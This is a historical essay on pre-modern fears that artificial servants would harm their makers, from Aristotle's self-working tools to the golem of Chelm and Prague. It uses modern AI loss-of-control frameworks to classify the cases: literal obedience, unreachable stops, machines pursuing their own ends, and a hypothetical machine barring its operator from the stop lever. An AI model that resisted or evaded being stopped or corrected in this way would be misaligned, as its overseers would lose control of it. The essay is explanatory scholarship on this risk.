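# Why people feared that a powerful machine would harm its operator, before modern AI

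## What does it mean for a machine to escape its maker's control?

Long before anyone built a computer, people told stories about artificial servants that injured those who made or used them. From the nineteenth century, some writers also argued seriously that real machines might come to threaten everyone. The history of this fear before modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs from antiquity to about 1970. Aristotle imagined in his *Politics* looms that could understand orders and work by themselves. *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (LaGrandeur, 2013) follows such servants from Aristotle to the Renaissance and describes their chief trait as being hard for their masters to control. The British mathematician I. J. Good later wrote about the "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog,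 2012) records that in 1970 he proposed an association to consider what would follow from such a machine.

The evidence comes from legend, fiction, argument and engineering practice, which differ in value. A legend such as that of the golem, a clay servant in Jewish tradition, shows what people found worth repeating about made servants, but not what any machine did. A work of fiction has an author and usually a date, so readers can at least ask what machinery the author had seen. An argument gives reasons that readers can test. Engineering practice, meaning the brakes, valves and guards that builders fitted to actual machines, records what went wrong often enough to be worth preventing. The four also influenced one another. When the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control, he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026)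 points out in a footnote, however, that the machines in the novel never take control.

### Agent, operator and loss of control

An artificial agent is a made thing that, once started, carries out a task without a person guiding each step. A mill that runs through the night is an artificial agent, but a spade is not, because it moves only when a hand moves it. The older word "automaton" is narrower and means a self-moving device, real or imagined, that imitates the action of a living thing. The operator is the person who sets the agent its task and expects to benefit. The operator is often the maker, but can also be someone who buys the machine or borrows it without permission.

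Loss of control means that a machine acts against its operator's intention and the operator cannot correct or stop it in time. Both conditions are necessary. If a mill grinds too coarsely but the miller can stop it at once, he still has control. A mill that nobody can stop is dangerous, but the miller has not yet lost control of it while it does what he wants.

People who write about AI today do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared a range of definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ on how capable the machine must be and whether anyone can recover control afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose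 AI, it is enough that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that in road safety the phrase can just mean a car turning off its driver's intended path.

We need the wider sense of escape to cover the older material. A story in which somebody stops the servant after it has ruined one household would fail the strict test, and so would nearly every industrial accident. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three levels: "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A runaway mill is a deviation. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one, depicts strict loss.

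The word "escape" can misleadingly suggest a machine that ends up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a person can lose control without the machine gaining any. The miller whose mill has buried his yard in flour has lost control because he can no longer get what he wanted, even though the mill does not rule him.

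### Breakage and misuse

A broken machine fails to work. If a cog strips and the millstones stop, the miller has no flour and a repair to pay for, but nothing is acting against him. Loss of control can happen even when a machine is in perfect repair. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about systems that contain AI, which can be dangerous "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". Its method comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem" (quoted in the blog post *System safety*, 2018).

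Breakage and loss of control can overlap, since one can cause the other. If a mill's brake snaps while the stones are turning, the miller faces both. Stix and colleagues list "pure malfunctions" as a possible trigger for loss of control, alongside misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. A practical test for loss of control is whether the machine keeps acting after its operator wants it to stop or change.

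Misuse means that the machine works as its operator wants, but the operator has bad aims. If a dishonest miller sets his mill to grind chalk into the flour, the fault lies with the miller, not the mill. Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Similarly, a man who starts a mill and throws its lever into the river has misused it, and nobody controls it afterwards.

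Some dangers come from neither misuse nor accident. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives the example of AI destabilizing nuclear deterrence, which could happen without anyone intending harm or any part failing. One of the oldest worries about machines, that people would come to depend on them too much, also belongs in this category.

### Five faults in one mill

Suppose a miller owns a mill that works by itself. One evening he fills the hopper, hangs up ten sacks, tells the mill to grind until they are full, and goes to bed. His control can fail in five ways.

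- Literal obedience: the agent does what its operator said, and he meant something else. One sack has a hole in it, so the sacks never fill, and by morning the mill has ground the seed corn he was keeping for spring.
- Unreachable stop: a way to halt the agent is missing, forgotten, or beyond the operator's power when he needs it. The miller wakes and runs down, but the lever is on the far side of the turning stones.
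- Ends of its own: the agent pursues aims that its maker did not give it. The mill now runs for the sake of running, and it slits each sack just before the flour reaches the top.
- Dependence: people rely on the machine so much that they can no longer afford to stop it. The village burned its hand mills for firewood years ago, so anyone who pulls the lever stops the bread as well.
- Unstable correction: each attempt to correct the machine makes its error larger. The flour is too coarse, so the miller screws the stones together, too far; the flour scorches, and he screws them apart again, further than before.

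Unstable correction is probably the least familiar of these, because the mill responds correctly throughout and the miller is trying hard. He is using feedback, which means adjusting a machine's next action by its measured output. Feedback normally makes errors shrink, but it can make them grow if the corrections are too large. Suppose that each time the miller checks the flour, he corrects the gap between the stones by *k* times the error he finds. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. With *k* = 2.5, it becomes −1.5 (the stones are now too close), then 2.25, then about −3.4. The errors grow whenever *k* is above 2. If the flour he checks left the stones one adjustment ago, that limit falls to 1, so a miller who safely used a *k* between 1 and 2 without the delay will now ruin his flour.

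Accident analysts distinguish this problem from the stuck lever. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes one question about a controller who acts on delayed or incorrect feedback, and another about a correct command that is blocked before it reaches the machine. The two problems need different repairs, because telling a miller about the flour sooner doesn't help if he can't reach the lever.

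The obvious cure for literal obedience is to let the machine use some judgement, but this makes it harder to control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes this tradeoff using four types of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows direct orders. Under implicit control it reads them with common sense, and under intention-based control it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Explicit control by itself is unsafe because orders taken literally can lead to unsafe acts, and it is impossible for an order like "Disobey me". But as the system gains freedom to interpret, its operator can predict it less well, and under full delegation he no longer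 commands it at all. For example, a mill that knows to spare the seed corn must decide for itself which grain to grind. People who mainly fear literal obedience will therefore want a machine to have more discretion than people who mainly fear that it will pursue ends of its own.

Real cases and good stories often combine faults; the sorcerer's apprentice, for one, suffers from literal obedience and an unreachable stop together.

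Sources disagree about whether dependence belongs on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets it aside as "passive" loss of control and discusses similar cases partly under human autonomy, while the *Singapore Consensus* counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control events from public information, also allows for chronic forms that fit no single threshold. On the definition above, dependence becomes loss of control once the machine does something its users do not want and they let it continue because they cannot bear the consequences of stopping it. Until then, it is a weakness in their position that they may not notice for years.

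### Why power matters

When a machine goes wrong, whether its operator can do anything about it depends largely on how much stronger or faster it is than he is. If a pepper grinder grinds too much, has a catch that sticks, or restarts on its own, its owner can put it in a drawer. If a river-driven mill has the same faults, he can lose his harvest or his arm.

A machine can be too strong to control, as when a wheel is too large for a person to hold still. Less obviously, it can be so fast that a working lever is useless. Suppose the miller needs ten minutes to notice the trouble, get downstairs and stop the stones. In that time, a mill that grinds one sack of grain an hour will waste a sixth of a sack, and one that grinds sixty will waste ten. If he has only ten sacks, he will stop the faster mill too late to save any of them. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*,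 made the same point with a car that hits the wall before its driver can react.

Power in this sense is relative to the operator. A miller who sleeps beside the stones may control a mill that would ruin a miller who lives across the valley from it. Chin and colleagues include force and reaction time in what they call "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. Cunning would also count, and it matters most when the machine has goals of its own, because a mill that could foresee the miller walking to the lever could bar the door to stop him.

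The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for severe loss of control over AI: the system has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The rough equivalents for the mill are its strength and speed, its fault, and the river and grain that the miller has given it. Removing any one of these reduces the danger. A pepper grinder with a bad fault, for example, is too weak to do much harm.

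Dependence is a partial exception. The village's mill need not be strong or fast, and a child might be able to stop it, but the village depends on it because the hand mills are gone. Chin and colleagues similarly claim that disruption alone can cause people to lose some control to AI systems far below superhuman ability.

### Who gets hurt

Barrett and colleagues report one view that losing control of a machine is itself a harm. The more common view, which is also more useful for understanding old stories and accidents, is that losing control creates a hazard that may lead to harm. For example, a mill can run out of control, empty its hopper and stop without harming anyone. When harm does follow, it can affect the operator, who may lose his corn or injure his hand, or a bystander, such as a carter in the yard. It can also affect a whole society, if every village has the same mill and none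 has kept another way to make flour.

The fear widened only partly in order, from the operator to bystanders to humanity. In the Renaissance tales that LaGrandeur studied, the master is in danger and may end up changing places with his slave. By 1863 Samuel Butler was writing that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", in an essay that opens lukeprog's timeline of arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk. But people still worried about the operator after they began to worry about humanity. Nearly a century after Butler, Wiener wrote about the bankruptcy of one factory owner alongside the ruin of a nation. Bystanders fit the sequence worst. They have little part in a story about a master and his slave or a prophecy about the human race, and they matter most in the record of real machinery, where a runaway engine could hurt anyone who stood near it.

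## Did ancient and medieval writers expect artificial servants to harm their masters?

Generally, they did not. Ancient and medieval stories contain many dangerous artificial beings, but most are guards, and the people they hurt are intruders. When a master comes to harm, it is usually because he or someone else misjudged the servant, not because it attacked him.

### Aristotle's self-working tools

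The oldest discussion of machines as servants is in a defence of slavery in Aristotle's *Politics*, written about 350 BC. Aristotle says that a household needs instruments in order to live, some lifeless, like a ship's rudder, and some living, like the look-out man. He considers a slave a living instrument that also belongs to somebody. He then supposes that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". The shuttle would weave and the plectrum would play the lyre with no hand to guide them, so master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. His examples of such instruments come from legend: the statues of Daedalus, and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which went to the assembly of the gods by themselves.

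Aristotle's machine is a substitute slave because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of or whether it looks human. A master who wants cloth keeps a slave because a person can take orders and a shuttle can't, so a shuttle that took orders would remove his reason for keeping the slave. LaGrandeur thinks this interest in the slave's function, rather than his physical form, gave Aristotle the idea of replacing slaves with smart machines.

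A few lines later, Aristotle complicates the point by distinguishing instruments of production from instruments of action. A shuttle is an instrument of production because it makes cloth, whereas people simply use a bed or a garment. He says that life is action, not production, and that a slave is an instrument of action. By this distinction, a self-working loom would replace the weaver's assistant, but a master would need something closer to the tripods to replace a household slave.

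Aristotle explains that people keep slaves because tools such as shuttles cannot work by themselves. He was not warning about machines, but he did think that some slaves would be their masters' enemies. He calls the slave "a living but separated part" of the master's body, and says that the two are friends with a common interest where the relation is natural. Where it rests only on law and force, as with some captives taken in war, he says the opposite holds. He does not discuss whether an intelligent shuttle would be its master's friend or enemy.

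### Attendants and guards

In Book 18 of Homer's *Iliad*, Hephaestus has attendants made of gold that look like living young women. They have minds, voices and strength, the gods have taught them skills, and they hold the lame god up as he walks. The tripods that Aristotle mentions stand in the same workshop, and they roll to the assembly on golden wheels and come home again. Neither the attendants nor the tripods harm anyone. Homer could therefore imagine intelligent, strong servants working close to their master without seeing them as a danger, perhaps partly because the master is a god.

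Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete, is much more dangerous, but only to strangers. In the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BC by Apollonius of Rhodes, he circles the island three times a day and throws rocks at Jason's crew when they try to land. His one weak point is a vein at the ankle, which only a thin skin covers. The sorceress Medea bewitches him from the ship until he grazes the ankle on a sharp stone, and the fluid that keeps him alive runs out. In another version, from the *Library* ascribed to Apollodorus, she promises to make him immortal and then pulls out the nail that closes the vein.

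Talos harms strangers because his job is to guard Crete, and he dies because one of them finds out how he works, so the ruler of Crete loses a guard. Neither Apollonius nor the *Library* has Medea try to persuade Talos to turn on the Cretans, though this would have been a small change to the story.

In a Chinese story from the *Liezi*, a Taoist book traditionally ascribed to Lie Yukou, a craftsman nearly dies because of his own creation, though the threat comes from a king. The craftsman, Yan Shi, presents King Mu with a figure that walks about moving its head. It sings in tune when he touches its chin and strikes poses in time when he touches its hand. The king, watching with his favourite concubine, can hardly believe that it isn't a man. Towards the end of the performance, the figure winks and makes "sundry advances to the ladies in attendance". The king is furious and would have had Yan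 Shi killed on the spot, but Yan Shi saves himself by taking the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint. The king then experiments with it, finds that it cannot speak without its heart or see without its liver, and is delighted.

It's hard to say whether Yan Shi ever lost control of the figure. Its movements had followed his wishes until the wink, which could have been a joke of his that went badly wrong or something the figure did unprompted. Either way, he could stop it immediately. The danger came from the king, who thought the figure was a man making advances to his women and held Yan Shi responsible. The story's date is also uncertain, because Chinese scholars have doubted since the Tang dynasty that the *Liezi* is as old as traditionally believed.

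The deadliest machines in this group appear in the *Lokapannatti*, a Buddhist text from Burma that ThePrint dates to the eleventh century. The historian Adrienne Mayor retells the legend in The Conversation's *Robots guarded Buddha's relics in a legend of ancient India*. In Roma-visaya, the Indian name for the Greek and Roman world, robots trade, farm, and catch and execute criminals. They also hunt down and kill any robot maker who tries to leave with the secret of building them. A young man from the Indian city of Pataliputta is reborn there, marries the master maker's daughter and steals the plans. He expects the robots to kill him before he can get home, so he sews the plans into his thigh. The robots kill him, but his son takes the body back to India, recovers the plans and builds mechanical soldiers for King Ajatasatru, who sets them to guard the Buddha's relics in an underground chamber.

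About two centuries later King Asoka finds the chamber. He wants to distribute the relics across his kingdom, as a prophecy had said a future king would, but he has to fight the robot guards first. In one version the engineer god Visvakarman shoots arrows into the bolts that hold them together. In another, the engineer's son explains how to disable and control them. Asoka ends up commanding the robots.

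The robot assassins of Roma-visaya killed a man who had learned to make robots, but he wasn't their master, and they were doing what the people who ran them wanted. Asoka's trouble is closer to loss of control. The guards were still carrying out the orders of a king who had been dead for two hundred years, against the person for whom the relics were meant. In the second version there was a way to stop them, but Asoka didn't know it. Even so, the guards endangered their master's successor, not their master.

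European writers also imagined artificial guards. In an Old French version of the *Aeneid* from about 1160, a golden archer watches over the tomb of a warrior queen, and in a history of Alexander the Great from about 1180, golden killer robots hold a bridge in India. The MIT Press Reader's *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment* gives both examples and notes that people in Latin Christendom did not then know how to make complex machines. The history book *The Restless Clock* describes a similar episode from the legends of King Arthur. Lancelot fights copper knights, one of which wounds him in the shoulder, and takes a key from a copper damsel. When he opens a copper chest with the key, a whirlwind of devils comes out, and the knights and the damsel collapse. According to the same book, real automata of the late Middle Ages and after also often attacked trespassers, but mostly in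 fun.

### The talking heads

In the twelfth century, the English monk William of Malmesbury told a story in which an artificial servant does contribute to its master's ruin. The master is Gerbert, a French scholar who became Pope Silvester II in 999. William knew that Gerbert could build real machines, and mentions a mechanical clock and a hydraulic organ at Rheims. He also believed that Gerbert had learned magic in Spain, stolen his teacher's book of magic and escaped by making a pact with the devil.

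In this account, Gerbert cast the head of a statue when all the planets were about to begin their courses. The head spoke only when spoken to, and it always answered truthfully with yes or no. Gerbert asked whether he would be pope, and it said yes. He asked whether he would die before he had sung mass at Jerusalem, and it said no. He didn't intend to go there, so he assumed he wouldn't die for a long time and didn't bother to repent of his sins. But there was a church in Rome called Jerusalem, where the pope sang mass three Sundays a year. While preparing for mass on one of those days, Gerbert fell ill. He consulted the head again and realised that he was dying. He called the cardinals together, lamented his crimes, and finally, raving, ordered them to cut him up and throw out the pieces.

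Gerbert made two mistakes. He thought of the wrong Jerusalem, and he misunderstood the head's "no". If he would not die before singing mass at Jerusalem, then he would sing mass there at some point, whether he planned to or not. But he assumed that he would be safe as long as he chose to stay away.

Because of the head, Gerbert lost time to repent, which for a monk like William was far worse than losing years of life. The head didn't make him ill, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have lived longer without it. The harm is smaller in *The flowers of history*, a later chronicle by Matthew of Westminster. Gerbert still misunderstands the answer, but he confesses before everyone and does not despair of God's mercy.

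The fault is close to literal obedience, except that the head answers a question instead of carrying out an order. Gerbert wanted to know how long he had left to live, but the head answered only the literal question. A human adviser who knew about the church could have asked which Jerusalem he meant. The head could only say yes or no, and only when asked. Gerbert could probably have discovered his mistake with one more question, but he had no reason to ask it until he was ill.

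William also describes guards of the usual sort in the same chapter. Gerbert and a servant find an underground palace near Rome, full of golden figures and lit by a single jewel. The figures seem to rush forward when anyone reaches for the treasure. When the servant takes a knife, they spring up with a great noise and a boy with a bow shoots at the jewel, leaving the thieves in the dark. They get out only because the servant, on Gerbert's advice, quickly throws the knife back.

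The best-known talking head belongs to Friar Bacon in Robert Greene's play *The Honorable History of Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, from about 1590. Greene based him on legends about Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century philosopher. According to LaGrandeur, the friar wants the head to build a defensive wall around England and to solve hard problems in mathematics and philosophy.

After seven years' work the head is nearly ready to speak. Bacon must be awake when it does, because he has to finish his magic at that moment. But he and Friar Bungay have watched it for sixty days and he can't stay up any longer, so he tells his assistant, Miles, to keep watch and wake him as soon as it speaks. During the night the head says "Time is." Miles thinks this is a feeble remark after so much effort, mocks it and lets his master sleep. Later it says "Time was", and he does the same. Then it says "Time is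 past", lightning flashes, and a hand appears and smashes the head with a hammer. Miles wakes Bacon only after this.

The head never disobeys Bacon or hurts him. It announces three times how matters stand, and the plan fails through human error. Miles had been told to wake his master when the head spoke, but he decided for himself whether its words were worth waking him for. Bacon hadn't told him what to expect, and had left himself no second chance, since everything depended on his assistant doing the right thing on one night. Bacon loses his seven years of work and the fame he had hoped it would bring, and drives Miles away with a curse.

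Another of Bacon's devices does lead to deaths. He owns a magic glass that shows distant events, and two young scholars use it to check on their fathers. They see their fathers kill each other in a duel, and the scholars then stab each other to death. Bacon breaks the glass and gives up magic. Like Gerbert's head, the glass gave its users true information.

### LaGrandeur's thesis

LaGrandeur (2010), in *Do Medieval and Renaissance Androids Presage the Posthuman?*, claims that all the creators in the fiction he examines risk losing control of their creations, and that this risk calls their own agency into question. He draws on Aristotle's idea of the slave as a separated part of the master's body. An artificial servant extends its master's powers, which delights him, but it also puts some of his power outside himself. If the servant stops obeying, the master loses part of what he was, and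 the two may even exchange roles. LaGrandeur adds that the servants represented what society feared about ambitious scholars.

None of the six artificial servants here (counting the relic guards as one) attacks its master or comes to rule him. Gerbert's head does harm its master, by giving a true answer that he misunderstands. The king nearly has Yan Shi killed, and Bacon loses his work because his human assistant fails him.

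These six famous stories are only a sample. Lucian's enchanted pestle, which its user could not stop, would raise the count, as would later legends in which a golem turns on its maker. LaGrandeur also writes mainly about the Renaissance, so Homer and the *Liezi* test a broader claim than his. The story of Friar Bacon fits his claim better. The friar says that the honour and renown of his whole life depend on the head, and when it breaks, his career as a magician is over. The servant never rebels, but the friar has put too much of himself into it.

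The idea that master and servant trade places is harder to support. Some of LaGrandeur's examples are spirits, which he counts as artificial servants, including Mephistopheles in Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus* and Ariel in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. Faustus does go from master to captive when his bargain falls due and the devils come for him. But he didn't make Mephistopheles, a devil who has his own purposes from the beginning, so Faustus made a bad deal with an enemy rather than losing control of a tool. Ariel asks for his freedom but keeps obeying Prospero until he is released.

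The phrase "in danger of losing control" is also too broad. Almost any story about a servant fits it, because a servant that always works perfectly doesn't give the author much of a plot. Storytellers need something to go wrong, so it is striking how rarely they chose revolt.

A reader of LaGrandeur's 2013 article asked whether anyone in the past had worried that a sufficiently intelligent machine could no longer ethically be treated as an instrument. LaGrandeur replied that there is little evidence of this in the West, because most people accepted Aristotle's view that some intelligent beings are naturally subservient. If he is right, most audiences would not have expected an artificial servant to have a grievance, which may explain why stories of machines revolting like slaves came only with modern fiction.

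E. R. Truitt, a historian of medieval automata, identifies a different worry. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, summarises her view as being that automata raised questions about identity and about the ethics of knowledge and creation. Gerbert's story fits this well. William objects to how Gerbert got the knowledge to make the head, not to the head itself, which is never wrong, and he treats Gerbert's gruesome death as proof of the pact with the devil. An apparent review of Truitt's book *Medieval Robots* also says that automata reached Latin Christians as gifts and spoils of war from Byzantium and the Islamic world, where they added to a ruler's aura and made western visitors feel technically inferior. This explains the guards better than LaGrandeur's thesis does, because a traveller who met such a machine at a foreign court would have wondered what its owner could do to him,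 rather than whether it would obey its owner.

Mayor finds both hopes and fears about artificial life in the ancient myths, according to Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, a review of her book *Gods and Robots*. Both can appear in the same story, depending on who controls the machines. In the relic legend, Asoka fights the guards and then has an army of them. Mayor thinks the legend could be much older than the medieval date most scholars give it, since Greek ambassadors were living in Pataliputta around 300 BC, though she admits she can't pinpoint the date.

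Signe Cohen, who has translated many of the Indian stories, reads them as stories about human nature. In a lecture reported by Ohio University (2018), she said that mechanical beings embody anxieties about what it means to be human. In some of the stories they are an entertaining blessing, and in others people look down on them. The king's anger in the *Liezi* also fits this reading, since it ends when Yan Shi shows him that the flirting automaton is made of leather and glue.

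## How did the golem come to crush its maker?

The golem is probably the best-known artificial servant that kills its maker, but for most of the legend's history it did not kill him. The Talmud, a collection of Jewish law and lore, tells of a rabbi who makes a man. The earliest known account of such a creature crushing its maker came more than a thousand years later, in a letter by a Christian that a German scholar printed in 1674. Jewish versions from before and after that date end differently.

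### A man who could not answer

The legend starts with a few lines of the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), translated in Sefaria's collection of golem texts, *The Golem*. A rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, realises that a colleague must have made him, and tells him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis make a calf every Friday and eat it. Only the man and the calf come to harm. In *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a 2016 museum catalogue, Peter Schäfer reads the passage as a joke about human fantasies of omnipotence, since the sages claim that the righteous could create a world but end up making a calf to eat.

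In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in Germany turned the story into a ritual and gave the creature its name. They shaped a figure from unploughed soil, then walked round it reciting combinations of the Hebrew letters and the name of God. To undo it, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. Gershom Scholem, a leading historian of Jewish mysticism, writes in his encyclopaedia entry *Golem*, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library, that no early source mentions any practical use for the golem, and that making one was a symbolic and ecstatic experience.

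Abraham Abulafia, a mystic who died in 1291, warned that if the person reciting the letters during the ritual mispronounced one, the corresponding part of his own body would move out of place. This injury would come from his mistake, not from the golem.

Medieval writers also told stories in which the golem itself warns against making golems. In two versions on Sefaria, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study for three years and create a man with *emet*, "truth", written on his forehead. In one, the man tells them not to make any more men, because people would fall into idolatry. He asks them to undo him, so they erase the first letter, aleph, leaving *met*, "dead", and he turns to ash. In the other, he scratches out the letter himself with a knife, then compares his makers to two apprentices who learn an architect's secrets, set up on their own and undercut him. He says that if people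 see that these two can make a man, they will think there is no other God. Jeremiah concludes that one should study such matters to understand the Creator's power, but never practise them.

So the famous way of stopping a golem, by erasing one letter, first appears in stories where the golem wants to be stopped.

### The servant who grew

The golem could become dangerous in the way machines are only after stories gave it work to do. LaGrandeur (2014), in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents*, follows Scholem in saying this had happened by the sixteenth century. The oldest record he cites is a manuscript about Samuel the Pious, whose mute golem travelled with him through Germany and France and waited on him. In 1625 the scholar Joseph Delmedigo wrote that many such tales were in circulation. In one, the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol made a woman who waited on him and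 gave him no trouble. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he took her apart into pieces of wood and hinges, much as Yan Shi did for his king.

The dangerous golem is the one attributed to Elijah, rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583. People called him *Baal Shem*, "master of the name", because they believed he could work wonders with the names of God. An unnamed Polish kabbalist wrote what seems to be the oldest account of his golem, probably between about 1630 and 1650. The kabbalist describes Elijah as "close to our time", which fits this date better than the one a century later that some modern accounts give. Several respectable people had told him that Elijah made a creature that did hard work for him for a long time, with the word *emet* hanging from its neck. Eventually Elijah took the word off "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust.

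Modern summaries sometimes add that Elijah had to destroy this golem because it kept growing. The passage mentions no growth and gives no reason for destroying the golem, and readers who know the later story will be tempted to supply its explanation.

A letter written in 1674 by Christoph Arnold, a German Christian poet, describes both the golem's growth and its maker's death. The scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed it in his *Sota*, an edition of a Jewish legal text, and Gelbin (2021) summarises it in *The Golem*. According to Arnold, Jews commonly make a golem to help with housework. It is very small at first, but it grows a little every day until it is stronger than its makers, who become afraid of it and remove the aleph. Rabbi Elijah let his golem grow so tall that he couldn't easily reach the word, and when he tried to destroy it, it fell on him and crushed him.

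Gelbin places the word on an amulet, but the blog post *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), which reproduces the passage, places it on the forehead. The post also says, though Gelbin does not, that Elijah ordered the golem to take off his boots so that it would have to bend down. When it did, Elijah rubbed out the letter, and the clay fell on top of him.

In this version, the golem obeys Elijah throughout, doing its housework and bending down when he tells it to. It is standing over him when he turns it off, and its heavy body falls and crushes him.

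### The family's account

Elijah's descendants told the story too. Rabbi Jacob Emden (1697–1776) said he had heard it from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. In Emden's account, translated by Shnayer Leiman in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, Elijah saw that the golem kept growing and feared it would destroy the universe. He pulled the holy name out of its forehead and it crumbled to dust, but as he did so the golem injured him and scarred his face.

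Accounts differ on how violent this golem was. In Gelbin's version it slaps its maker, and in Sefaria's summary it fights back and scratches his forehead. In Leiman's translation it injures him, which could mean a deliberate blow or an accident in the struggle. The maker survives in all three.

Emden's account is also hard to date. Gelbin assigns it to the early eighteenth century, while other writers say that it comes from his autobiography and give the year 1748. Leiman takes his text from one of Emden's responsa, written answers to questions of Jewish law, and lists related passages in three other works by Emden. One was printed in 1748 and another in 1768. The autobiography was not published until 1896, so those writers may have taken the date 1748 from a different book. If Emden remembered correctly, the story is older than any of these dates, because his father died in 1718. The family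 would then have been telling it within about forty-five years of Arnold's letter.

Ashkenazi himself had written about the golem without mentioning any danger. In a responsum that refers to his ancestor's creation, he asks whether a golem can count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. He decides that it cannot, since Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the man Rava created if he had been of use. He also reasons that a maker who destroys his golem does not commit bloodshed, because no woman gave birth to it.

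### Whose warning is it?

Gelbin traces the template for the fatal version to Arnold, and finds that the path from old Jewish folklore to the modern golem is much less certain than people assume. Christians who wrote about golems were often hostile. In 1614 Samuel Brenz, a convert from Judaism, accused Jews of making them by sorcery. A Jewish writer, Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, replied the next year that Jews had lost the ability after Talmudic times, and that in Germany "our Golems" were born from their mothers' bodies. A century later, the Christian scholar Johann Jakob Schudt repeated the tale of Elijah as an example of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies".

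The folklorist Jakob Grimm brought Arnold's story to a wide German readership in 1808. He kept the boots and the fall but dropped Elijah's name, calling the victim only "the Jew", who had carelessly let his golem grow too tall. Four years later, Grimm's publisher Achim von Arnim, whose dining club excluded Jews and even the children of converts, put a greedy Jewish golem-maker into a novella.

This history does not prove that Christians invented the dangerous golem. Arnold attributed the story to Polish Jews, and the kabbalist's account shows that Jews were talking about Elijah's golem independently of Arnold. Emden's version also includes the golem's growth and the fear of it, and he cites a Jewish source for both, though he could in principle have known the printed letter. Scholem treats the growing golem as part of popular Jewish legend.

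The evidence for Elijah's death is weaker. No known Jewish text before Arnold mentions it, and both Jewish accounts of Elijah's golem leave him alive. A Christian who saw making golems as sorcery would have liked an ending that killed the sorcerer, but Elijah's descendants had an obvious motive for reducing a humiliating death to a scar. There is no neutral witness, so the crushing may have begun as a Jewish story, a Christian addition, or a misunderstanding as the story was retold.

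The story of the rabbi crushed by his golem is early modern, and it owes much of its fame to people who used it to make Jews look sinister or foolish. The older Jewish warning is about idolatry, so writers have little basis for citing the golem as an ancient Jewish warning about technology. The story may still describe a real way for control to fail.

### The move to Prague

Most people now associate the golem with Judah Loew, a rabbi of Prague who died in 1609, but nobody connected him with one until long after his death. Shnayer Leiman points out in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* that no Hebrew work from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century mentions Loew's golem. When Yedidiah Weil, a rabbi born in Prague, listed famous golems in a 1780 sermon, he named Elijah's and one made by an earlier Prague rabbi, but not Loew's. Scholem guessed that the legend passed from Elijah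 to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century, but the earliest known version of the Loew legend is in an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn, according to Dekel and Gurley's *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025).

The version that became standard is by Leopold Weisel, a Jewish physician and folklorist. Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, call it near-canonical and date it to 1847. Weisel's Loew makes a servant who chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets. Such servants, Weisel remarks, need no food or wages and don't answer back when scolded. The golem runs on a magic formula in its mouth, which Loew takes out every Friday so that it will rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem flies into a rage, tears down houses, uproots trees and throws rocks about. By the time people reach Loew, the Sabbath has begun, and religious law forbids him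 to create or destroy anything. But the service that counts is the one at the city's oldest synagogue, and it has not yet started. Loew runs out and tears the formula from the golem's mouth, and the golem crumbles to pieces.

Weisel's version ends with Loew so frightened that he never wants to make another such servant. This is hard to reconcile with Gelbin's reading of the rabbi's escape as a sign of an optimistic Enlightenment belief in reason and technical progress. Weisel's text already includes the rampage, which people often think was added later. He replaced the dangerous growth of Arnold's golem with rage, but he doesn't explain why one missed rest should make the golem furious.

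The Prague story may not have started as a warning either. In 1837, Berthold Auerbach published a version that connects the golem with a local custom of reciting the Sabbath psalm twice. Starting the Sabbath a second time would explain the custom.

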